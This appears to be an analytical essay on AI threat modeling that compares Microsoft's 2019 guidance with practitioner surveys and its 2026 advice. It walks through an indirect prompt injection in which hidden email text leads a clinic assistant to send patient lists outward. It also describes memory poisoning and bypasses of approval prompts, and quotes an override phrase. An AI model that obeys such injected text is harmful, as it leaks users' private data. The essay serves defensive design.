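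*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes a test of existing methods in a small or medium-sized company. The researchers compared the threats each method produced with a list of ten from OWASP, a software security group, and asked practitioners for their opinions of the methods. This is a useful check for language models, which the 2019 guidance barely considers. But a team could get a perfect score just by reading the OWASP list, so the score doesn't measure whether a method helps people find threats that nobody has listed yet.

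Evidence on threat modeling is also scarce outside AI. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) note in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few studies of any kind look at how organizations use threat modeling.

### Attacks on the model and ordinary security

A reviewer can get good answers to the 2019 questions only from people who understand what kind of attack each question is about. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Each practitioner drew a project's pipeline and discussed possible threats to it. The interviewers then described specific attacks and asked how these would work against the project.

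When asked about the model, several people talked about the computers around it. One said that an attacker who wanted to fool the model with altered inputs would have to know which keys the company used. Another thought that finding out whose records were in the training data would require logging in to the company's computer. A third said that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, even though the data came from users' uploads. Someone who thinks this way could answer Microsoft's question about poisoned data by describing protections for the computers, such as a firewall.

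A fourth person took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module instead of a model that responds to a hidden trigger. This person misunderstood the question, but the worry was sensible, since attackers reached users of PyTorch and LiteLLM through malicious Python packages. The 2019 guidance covers both kinds of attack, which suits people who don't separate them. But its comparisons with ordinary security could add to the confusion. A data scientist who reads that data poisoning resembles a Trojaned host might conclude that the remedy is to secure the host.

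Diagrams came more naturally to these practitioners. Eleven of the 15 explained their project as a series of steps, and six described several models or pipelines. This supports Shostack's view that a team should start by drawing the system.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues gave an anonymous questionnaire to 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries. Before naming any attack, they asked respondents about the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI. The answers contained 35 mentions of ordinary security problems and 21 of attacks on machine learning. Another 52 mentions were about data, many of them too vague to classify.

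Twenty-four people, or 17.3 percent, said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five of them described an attack on a model. Three cases involved altered inputs and two involved poisoned data. Two of the altered-input cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The other 19 people described data breaches or ordinary incidents such as stolen computing power, or gave too little detail to classify the incident.

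In one of the poisoning cases, employees who labeled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled the work or sabotaged it. An access check would not have stopped them, because they had permission to write the labels. In their 2019 questions, Marshall and colleagues ask who can contribute to the data, and a complete answer would have included these employees.

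The questionnaire also contained an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it. Ratings of concern are therefore a poor guide to which threats a team understands. The sample may be better informed than most practitioners, because some people the researchers contacted declined to take part, saying they knew too little.

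Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They found that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning was not. This is weak evidence for including a security engineer in every review. The two tests for security gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for machine learning gave 0.056 and 0.101. With six tests, the significance threshold would normally be lowered from 0.05 to about 0.008, and neither security result would meet it. The researchers recruited some of the 12 at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the paper.

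The same professionals considered information disclosure and tampering the most critical STRIDE threats to machine learning. Most of them worried least about denial of service and elevation of privilege. Marshall and colleagues compare altered inputs to these two categories, which might lead an engineer with similar views to take altered inputs less seriously.

Kakkad and colleagues also gave 15 students two short hacking exercises. In one, the students fed bad data to a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a cookie. Afterward, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The researchers measured attitudes, not the ability to find threats, but the exercise would be an easy way to prepare a team for Microsoft's question about how the team would attack its own training data sources.

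### Who is responsible for the model's security

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. They recruited through a freelancing site and did not mention security beforehand, to avoid attracting only people interested in it. Nearly half the participants had not heard of attacks on machine learning as a subject, and only one had put a defense in place.

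Most participants had no clear idea who should protect models. One said that no particular person was responsible for security, and another that nobody at the companies where they had worked cared about protecting models. Others assigned the job to security programmers, web developers, IT staff or the owner of the company. In interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, four of the 15 practitioners likewise passed responsibility for attacks on models to someone else, such as a client or another team.

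Data scientists and security engineers, whom Marshall and colleagues wanted to bring together, often didn't work with each other. A data scientist and manager in banking told Mink and colleagues that they had never worked on a project with the company's security team. The 2019 guidance was therefore right about the problem, but it depends on someone arranging for the two groups to meet. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle requires a design review. At a company with no such rule, a data scientist who doesn't know about the attacks has no reason to ask for a review, and a security engineer may not know that the model exists.

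Mink and colleagues also found that people mostly learned what a project, employer or client required, and that these requirements almost never included attacks on machine learning. A client who required answers to five of Microsoft's 33 questions might therefore achieve more than a company that posted all of them on an internal website.

Even people who accept the problem may not have time for it. One participant said that project schedules were so tight that no time or energy remained for defenses. Another, who worked on financial predictions, said that accuracy came first because the bank did not want to lose money, and that the security staff would have to adapt. The defended pedestrian detector described earlier missed slightly more pedestrians when nobody was attacking it, a loss of accuracy of the kind this participant would have rejected.

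### What data scientists can answer

Interviews by Mink and colleagues suggest that some of the review questions are harder to answer than they appear. Several data scientists did not know how their data had been collected or what protections it had before it reached them. A data engineer knew little about how the modelers would use the data. Some participants assumed that data was safe because it came from inside the company or from a client.

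A security engineer and a data scientist meeting alone could therefore be unable to work out where the data comes from and who can contribute to it, so the person who collects the data has to be there too. In the futures company, that is the engineer who runs the scraper, but in a large organization it may be someone in a department that neither of the other two has dealt with.

None of the participants monitored a model for attacks. One compared current data with data from a month earlier, which partly answers Microsoft's question about telemetry. This participant's company gave outsiders access to its models through a programming interface, so any customer could send an altered input. But the participant believed that altered inputs would be a danger only if someone got deep into the company's own systems. A reviewer who wrote down this answer without checking it would have recorded the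 threat as dealt with.

Mink and colleagues noticed similar misunderstandings even after defining the attacks and giving examples, and it took detailed discussion to clear them up. This supports Microsoft's decision to write questions for a conversation instead of a form to fill in. It also means at least one person in the conversation has to know the attacks well enough to recognize a bad answer.

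Implementing the defenses may be harder than answering the questions. Many of Microsoft's countermeasures come from academic papers, but one participant estimated that perhaps one practitioner in ten could read such papers, and another said that reproducing their results was never straightforward. Many participants wanted defenses built into the libraries and cloud platforms they already used, much as Marshall had hoped in 2020, but none of them knew of any such defenses.

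*ThreMoLIA* (2025), developed with an industry partner, proposes having a language model do part of the work of threat modeling. It criticizes existing threat modeling tools, including Microsoft's, for requiring manual work and security skills and for not covering threats specific to language models.

Newer research also suggests that security staff need help recognizing machine learning risks. The interviewers in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) showed people who work in security operations a list of five risks of language models, including made-up answers and performance that declines over time, because security experts might not have these risks in mind. The list was a precaution, so its use doesn't show how many participants needed it.

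### How much access outsiders have

Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to assume that an attacker already has access to the training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in practice. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. It therefore represents the guidance's original readers better than it represents the many teams that now build products on another company's language model.

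Only 6.6 percent of respondents said that their training data was open to the public, while 71.6 percent said that outsiders had no access to it. To plant a backdoor through the training data and trigger it, an attacker needs access to both the data and the model's inputs, and 4.7 percent of respondents allowed both. Researchers have usually assumed that attackers have much more access. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, and the other three altered more.

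Access to the finished model was more common. About a third of respondents let outsiders query the model and see its output, while a quarter gave outsiders no access at all. The table compares the number of queries respondents allowed with the number that published attacks needed.

| Queries | Practitioners allowing this many | Papers on altered inputs | Papers on model copying |
|---|---|---|---|
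| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most of the attacks needed more queries than a strict limit would allow, but they would still work against the companies that set no limit. Even a low limit doesn't protect every model. The method that copied the two-input price model would copy a logistic regression with 98 inputs in 99 queries if the service returned exact probabilities. Over a quarter of respondents worked with data with only 10 to 100 features. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between a model's input size and the number of queries its owners allowed.

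These results suggest that a review would work better if its questions were ordered by who can query the model. If a model has no outside callers, the team can cover confidence scores and partners quickly and spend more time on suppliers. If anyone can send unlimited queries, the questions about confidence scores and partners should come first. The 2019 guidance doesn't sort its questions by access, so reviewers have to sort them themselves.

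All these answers are self-reported. Grosse and colleagues note that respondents could describe only the routes they knew about, so the real exposure may be greater.

### Why surveys and experiments disagree about poisoning

Poisoning was the largest concern in Microsoft's 2020 survey of 28 organizations. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, however, many practitioners dismissed it, most often saying that outsiders could not reach their data. Later experiments showed that an outsider can poison a large public dataset cheaply. These findings are compatible because the practitioners were mostly describing their own data, while the experiments concerned public datasets.

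Practitioners tend to think of the finished dataset, but an attacker may target its source. In the 2023 survey, at least 42 percent of respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders took some of it from public sources, and 10 percent took more than three-quarters of it from them. Even if no outsider can edit their database, an attacker who controls one of those sources could corrupt the data they collect from it, as with the futures company that scraped prices from a website under an attacker's control.

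It also matters whether researchers measure poison as a percentage of the dataset or as a number of records. Suppose a company has a million training records, 10,000 of them (1 percent) from the public web. An attacker who has to alter 10 percent of the dataset needs 100,000 records and can't succeed through the web alone. If 250 records are enough, as they were for the gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues, the attacker needs only 2.5 percent of the public portion. That result came out two years after the 2023 survey, which compared practitioners' data with older, percentage-based attacks.

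A model that the company downloaded may also be poisoned. Almost half of the respondents (48.1 percent) adapted models from third parties. Restricting access to their own datasets does not protect them from poisoned data that the original developer trained on.

Some practitioners were right to dismiss the threat. One respondent in the 2022 survey used data from clinical studies that their own organization ran, so an outsider had little chance of interfering, though a dishonest employee could still alter the records. The experiments on web data barely apply to such a project.

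The true number of attacks may be higher than the small number reported, since poisoning can go unnoticed. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners a version of Microsoft's question about noticing poisoned data. Practitioners rated from 1 to 100 how detectable attacks were and how easily they could assess the quality of their training data. The answers clustered so evenly around 50 that the researchers considered them uninformative and left them out of the analysis.

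## How Microsoft applied and revised its guidance

Microsoft requires security reviews of its own products, so it is better placed than anyone to find out whether the 2019 questions work, but it has published almost nothing on the subject. Its public documents show that it tested many AI products and then, in 2026, rewrote much of its threat modeling advice but left the 2019 page unchanged.

### Signs of use

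In a 2020 post, Microsoft wrote that its Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team "routinely assesses" the security of critical machine learning systems and works with product teams on what it finds. The post lists the 2019 guidance as a resource for developers. Microsoft did not say whether the Azure team used the questions in that guidance, or how many systems it had assessed.

A year later, Microsoft released a framework for assessing the risk of AI systems from data collection through deployment, backup and recovery, and recommended using the 2019 guidance alongside it. The company warned that focusing on academic attacks against models oversimplifies the problem. It also wanted AI researchers, machine learning engineers, security architects and security analysts to take part, whereas the 2019 guidance was intended for discussion between two professions. An engineer at Boston Consulting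 Group said the firm already followed practices from the framework, but this is not evidence about the questions in the 2019 guidance.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest numbers. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses before outsiders do, had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who helped write the 2019 guidance, also co-wrote the paper. However, the paper gives no count of design reviews, which differ from red teaming because a red team tests a running system, while a design reviewer may have only a diagram.

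One of its cases does support the 2019 guidance. A video-processing service used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and an attacker could have uploaded a crafted file to reach the service's internal resources. Marshall and colleagues put this kind of ordinary library bug last on their list of threats. The team fixed it in the usual way, by updating the component and cutting it off from the network.

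NetSPI, a security testing company, published a case study of its work for Microsoft. The case study is marketing, so its praise counts for little. NetSPI reports 28 tests that informed more than 70 products and uncovered 126 vulnerabilities, or 4.5 per test. It does not separate AI flaws from ordinary ones. Daniel Moore, a Microsoft security engineer, says in the case study that without structured criteria, any testing for AI vulnerabilities "would be completely ad-hoc".

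The case study describes a company with no established standard to test AI against, even though Microsoft's 2019 guidance had already listed threats with severity ratings. NetSPI had a reason to exaggerate the gap because it was selling a way to fill it. Still, the guidance is of limited use to a tester because it has no criteria for passing or failing.

None of these accounts reports how many reviews used the 2019 questions or what reviewers found by asking them. The number may be modest, since Microsoft now advises companies to automate much of their security checking and to prioritize human reviews for their most critical systems. If it follows its own advice, its reviewers probably use the questions, which were written for conversation, on only some of its AI products.

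### Starting from what could be lost

On February 3, 2026, Microsoft announced SDL for AI, an expansion of its Security Development Lifecycle. The company argued that AI systems collapse the clear trust boundaries of conventional software because prompts, plugins, retrieved data, stored memories and outside services all feed into one model. Later that month, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explained how to threat model AI systems.

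The 2019 guidance is organized around attacks that researchers had demonstrated. The newer advice is to begin with assets, the things the team wants to protect, including users' safety, their trust in the system, and the integrity of its instructions and actions. Mauri and Damiani had asked for a similar approach in 2021.

Suppose the clinic's assistant tells a patient to eat breakfast before an operation that requires an empty stomach. Nobody attacked the assistant and no data leaked, so none of the eleven threats from 2019 fits. A team that had listed patients' safety as an asset would have had to consider this kind of error.

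Trust is a harder asset to work with because a team can't draw it on a data flow diagram and would struggle to measure a partial loss of it. Microsoft's most practical suggestion is to ask what the system should never do. The clinic could set two rules that an engineer can build and test: the assistant must never give advice on preparing for surgery, and it must never cancel more than one booking without a member of staff.

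The red team had reached a similar view by testing products. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing a harmful outcome first and then working backward to the ways an attacker could cause it, because this is more likely to produce findings that matter outside the laboratory. In their example, the same language model could help a novelist or summarize patients' records, and the second use is far riskier.

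### Harm without an attacker

Marshall and colleagues wrote mostly about attackers, trolls and dishonest partners. The February advice also covers accidents, such as when a user accepts a wrong answer because the product makes it hard to spot mistakes, or relies on a safeguard that doesn't exist.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also think harmful chatbot content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when somebody works to extract it. In one operation, they tested an image generator with prompts that described people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labeled the people in the images by hand. This tested for the kind of bias that, as Shostack had found, the 2019 questions did not cover.

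In *How to deploy AI safely* (May 2025), Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI, suggested that teams look for possible accidents by imagining the AI replaced with a room full of well-meaning but inexperienced new hires. For example, a clinic wouldn't let a new receptionist cancel a whole day's appointments without asking somebody, so it shouldn't let an AI do so either. The comparison works less well for attacks, because even a new receptionist would find it odd to get an email saying "ignore your previous instructions".

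Zunger also wants a written safety plan that begins with the idea for a project and continues until the project shuts down. This addresses Shostack's worry that readers of the 2019 questions would put off threat modeling until just before launch.

### How a stranger's text gets past both checks

The most important change is that Microsoft now treats the assembly of the prompt as a security boundary in its own right. Before a language model answers, other software combines the developer's instructions, the user's question, any retrieved documents and perhaps some stored memories into one input. The 2019 guidance relies on two checks at the edge of a service, whether the caller has permission and whether the input is well formed. An attack on the clinic's assistant shows why these checks aren't enough.

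1. A stranger emails the clinic. The message asks about parking and also contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to send tomorrow's appointment list to an outside address. The mail server accepts it, since anyone may write to a clinic.
2. The next morning a receptionist logs in and asks the assistant to summarize the new email. The service checks who is calling and finds an employee with every right to ask.
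3. The service checks the request. It is a short sentence in plain English, so it is well formed.
4. The software fetches the new messages and adds their text to the prompt, next to the developer's instructions and the receptionist's question. Both checks have already finished.
5. The model processes all of this as one stream of text. It has no dependable way to tell which words came from the developer, the receptionist or the stranger, and it may follow the hidden instruction.
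6. The assistant sends the list using the receptionist's permissions. The mail system sees an authorized user sending an email.

Both checks worked correctly, but they examined the caller and the request, and the harmful words came from someone who never called the service. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw disclosed in 2025, worked in much the same way.

Stricter versions of the two checks would not help much. If the clinic required signed email, it could verify who sent a message, but the contents could still be unsafe to obey. For example, a patient could forward a stranger's text without noticing the hidden part. Because emails are free text, a format rule strict enough to exclude every possible instruction would also exclude most real messages.

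Marshall and colleagues came closest to this problem in their entry on neural net reprogramming. Its account of a crafted query that turns a system to a different task reasonably describes someone typing a malicious prompt into a chatbot today. But the remedies assume that the attacker sends queries to the system directly. That assumption fails in the clinic, where the stranger has no account to close and the logs show the receptionist's account.

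The omission was understandable in 2019, because Microsoft's era of AI copilots began only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. Those products connected language models to tools, databases and outside text. The omission is harder to excuse in 2026, because Marshall and colleagues had called the guidance a living document that would change with the threats.

Treating prompt assembly as a boundary helps because the software fetched the email, so at step 4 it can identify the text as external even if the model can't reliably do so. The software can label or encode that text to mark it as untrusted, as Microsoft recommends. It could also stop the assistant from sending anything while the prompt contains external text, which is the stronger measure because it doesn't depend on how the model treats a label. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that defenses such as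 cleaning inputs and training models to rank their instructions can reduce the risk but not remove it. They advise teams to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, including any private information in its prompt.

### Limiting what an agent can do

If prevention will sometimes fail, a team has to decide how much damage one failure can cause. Microsoft overstates the contrast when it says that teams doing traditional threat modeling assume they can remove risks completely, while those doing AI threat modeling try to contain them. Ordinary threat modeling already allowed for partial defenses, and the 2019 questions start from the premise that the training data is compromised and then cover recovery. The newer advice differs because it limits the system's actions, while the older questions were mostly about repairing its data.

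Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* (May 2026) turns this into four design rules for agents. A team should give each agent a narrow job, start it with no permissions, use ordinary code to determine when a person must approve an action, and give the agent an identity separate from the user's.

All four would have helped the clinic. One agent could have read email without being able to send any, and another could have changed bookings without seeing the email. Code could have held any message with more than one patient's details until a person approved it. If the assistant had had its own identity, the logs would have shown that it sent the list, and the clinic could have revoked its access without locking out the receptionist.

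The rule about approval matters because a model that decides when to request help can be manipulated into not requesting it. But human approval can also fail. In an account of its 2026 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft says its red team saw people ignore approval prompts and attackers bypass the prompts by planting a policy in the agent's memory.

### Memory as something strangers can write to

An agent's memory is information it keeps from one conversation for use in later ones. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains how this lets an attacker delay an attack. In its hypothetical example, a user opens a shared document with hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it but does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's text to its memory. From then on, the attacker receives every update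 to the user's schedule, and the user has little reason to connect this with the document.

The post draws on flaws reported by three outside researchers, the first of whom was Johann Rehberger, who built Husky AI. Microsoft recommends saving a memory only if it reflects what the user wanted and carries a record of its source. Ordinary software, not instructions to the model, should control who can access the memory. The system should also recheck each memory before using it, since one that was safe to store may have become outdated or been altered.

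The 2019 questions still work well for a memory store, which acts like a small training set but changes the system's behavior without any training. A reviewer can ask who is able to contribute to it, whether the team could trace when a bad entry arrived, and whether the team could quarantine that entry or restore an earlier version. If an assistant reads email, anyone with the address can contribute. Microsoft reports that email is the main route its red team has seen for poisoning memory. Recovery is easier than it was for the futures company, because deleting a memory requires no retraining.

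Tracing is still incomplete. Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory changes in an audit log that security staff can search. Microsoft describes a full trail, from the source document to the memory to its later effects, as a goal.

Microsoft makes a related point about monitoring in a post that continues the February announcement. In its example, an email agent asks a research agent for information. The research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the text back as trusted material, and the email agent then forwards confidential documents to outsiders. The usual health checks detect nothing wrong because no program crashes or reports an error. Marshall and colleagues had asked how a team would notice outputs that were wrong but caused no error, and this example shows why the question is still useful.

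Microsoft's 2026 guidance on logging is more specific than anything it suggested in 2019. It says a team should log what went into each prompt and where it came from, which tools the agent used, and what permissions it had at the time. If the team can't use those logs to reconstruct what an agent did, Microsoft says the system may not be ready for release.

### A failure in every million interactions

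Risk managers often rank threats by multiplying impact by likelihood, as Bitton and colleagues did. Microsoft argues that this doesn't work for very large systems, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. It wants teams to use impact to decide which threats to deal with first, and likelihood to decide how to respond. Teams may send rare but severe failures to people for review, but frequent ones need automatic controls.

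The arithmetic depends on the size of the service. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the volume for mid-2025 in its title:

2,500,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2,500 failures a day

Microsoft's published figures are lower. Microsoft (2026) told investors that one of its compliance tools had audited 24 billion Copilot interactions in the last quarter of 2025, or about 260 million a day. At one failure per million interactions, that would mean 260 failures a day. The estimate is rough, because Microsoft (2026) put the total to date at just over 50 billion in July, which is hard to reconcile with 24 billion in a single quarter. If the clinic's assistant handles 200 messages a day, it would fail this way about once in 14 years at the same rate.

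Microsoft is right that "one in a million" can give a false sense of safety, but the multiplication isn't really to blame. Suppose one failure exposes a patient's records, costs $10,000 and happens once in a million messages. Another wastes 10 cents of somebody's time and happens once in a thousand. At ChatGPT's volume, the daily costs are:

Exposed records: 2,500 × $10,000 = $25,000,000

Wasted time: 2,500,000 × $0.10 = $250,000

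Multiplying impact by likelihood puts the severe failure first by a factor of 100. It would do the same at the clinic, since the number of messages affects both lines equally. The order goes wrong when a team replaces the numbers with scores from 1 to 5. If the exposed records score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, and the wasted time scores 2 and 4, the products are 5 and 8, so the team works on the wasted time first.

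Attackers can change how likely a failure is, which is a better reason to distrust likelihood estimates. The 14-year estimate applies only to accidents. A model may follow a certain hidden instruction only once in a million ordinary conversations, but an attacker who finds wording that works can send it to every clinic in the country.

Applying Microsoft's rule for choosing a response also requires the daily count, because a failure that is rare in each conversation can still be far too common to review by hand. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 2,500 daily failures would take about 417 hours a day, the work of about 52 people on eight-hour shifts.

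The 2019 severity ratings leave out likelihood, so a team that followed them was already ranking threats by harm. Putting impact first is therefore a smaller change than it appears. Neither approach helps a small team choose between two catastrophic threats when it has time for only one, so the team then has to consider which is more likely.

### A link to advice that isn't there

Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program, includes a library of "patterns and practices" to help other organizations adopt Microsoft's methods. One page in the library, *Complete AI threat modeling*, lists recommended actions with a resource for each. In June 2026, it advised treating all external input to a generative AI application that handles sensitive data as untrusted and isolating that input from the system's instructions, and it listed the 2019 guidance as the resource for this.

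The 2019 guidance never discusses isolating input from instructions. Its closest advice is to validate training data from users and to reject malformed input. A developer who followed the link to learn how to isolate a stranger's email would find advice to check its format, and the email in the clinic example passes that check. The late-February post would have been a much better page to link to, since it recommends separating instructions from untrusted content and marking that content as untrusted.

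The link shows that Microsoft still considered the 2019 guidance current. Microsoft revised its advice by publishing new pages without changing the old one, so readers get different advice depending on which page they find.

### What followed the February announcement

When it announced SDL for AI, Microsoft promised practical guidance on six subjects "in the coming months". Ten months later, the results were uneven.

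| Subject | What followed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threat modeling | A full post later in February |
| Observability | A post with five steps for adding it to the SDL |
| Memory protections | A post on June 22, mostly about Microsoft 365 |
| Agent identity and permissions | Partly covered by the May post on agents, which Microsoft did not present as SDL guidance |
| Model publishing | No dedicated guidance apparent |
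| Shutdown mechanisms | No dedicated guidance apparent |

Microsoft may have covered the last two somewhere less prominent, or only for its own staff. It has also released a white paper with Nvidia on the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That paper is for companies that adopt models, but the promised guidance was about releasing them.

The gap in the guidance on model publishing matters because the 2019 questions also omit the subject, and the exposed storage link showed that Microsoft's own researchers needed advice on it. Shutdown is also difficult to handle. If the clinic switches off its assistant halfway through moving 40 appointments, some patients may have lost their old time without getting a new one. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the assistant should finish, stop or undo what it has done.

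### What the newer advice leaves out

The futures company would get little help from the 2026 posts. They list data poisoning as a threat but include no questions about who can contribute to the data, whether a supplier could report a breach, or whether the team could remove bad records and retrain. In these posts, Microsoft usually uses "provenance" to mean the source of a retrieved document or a memory. The late-February post contains only four questions for a team to answer, plus a list of six things to find out about how the system works.

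The newer posts also omit the severity ratings for each threat, the comparisons with familiar security problems, and small practical steps such as rounding confidence scores. Many of these omissions make sense for a team that builds on another company's model and never sees the training data. But a team that trains its own model still needs the 2019 questions, and the February posts don't direct readers to them.

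Both the old and the new advice leave some problems open. Microsoft tells teams to separate instructions from data, but a useful email often contains an instruction. A patient who emails a clinic's assistant "Please move my appointment to Tuesday" is an outsider, yet the clinic bought the assistant to act on such requests. For bookings, a rule that patients may move only their own appointments solves most of the problem. A rule is much harder to write for a general office assistant, which may receive a reasonable request from almost anyone about almost anything.

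Investigators need logs containing the full text of prompts to work out what happened, but the clinic's prompts contain patients' messages, so the log becomes another store of medical information to protect. Microsoft acknowledges that teams must balance investigation against privacy and legal limits on keeping data, and leaves them to decide how.

Neither set of advice says how much remaining risk is too much, or who should decide. Microsoft tells teams to rethink a feature that they can't defend without unacceptable harm. In practice, the product manager who promised the feature to customers may be the one who has to decide whether the harm is unacceptable.
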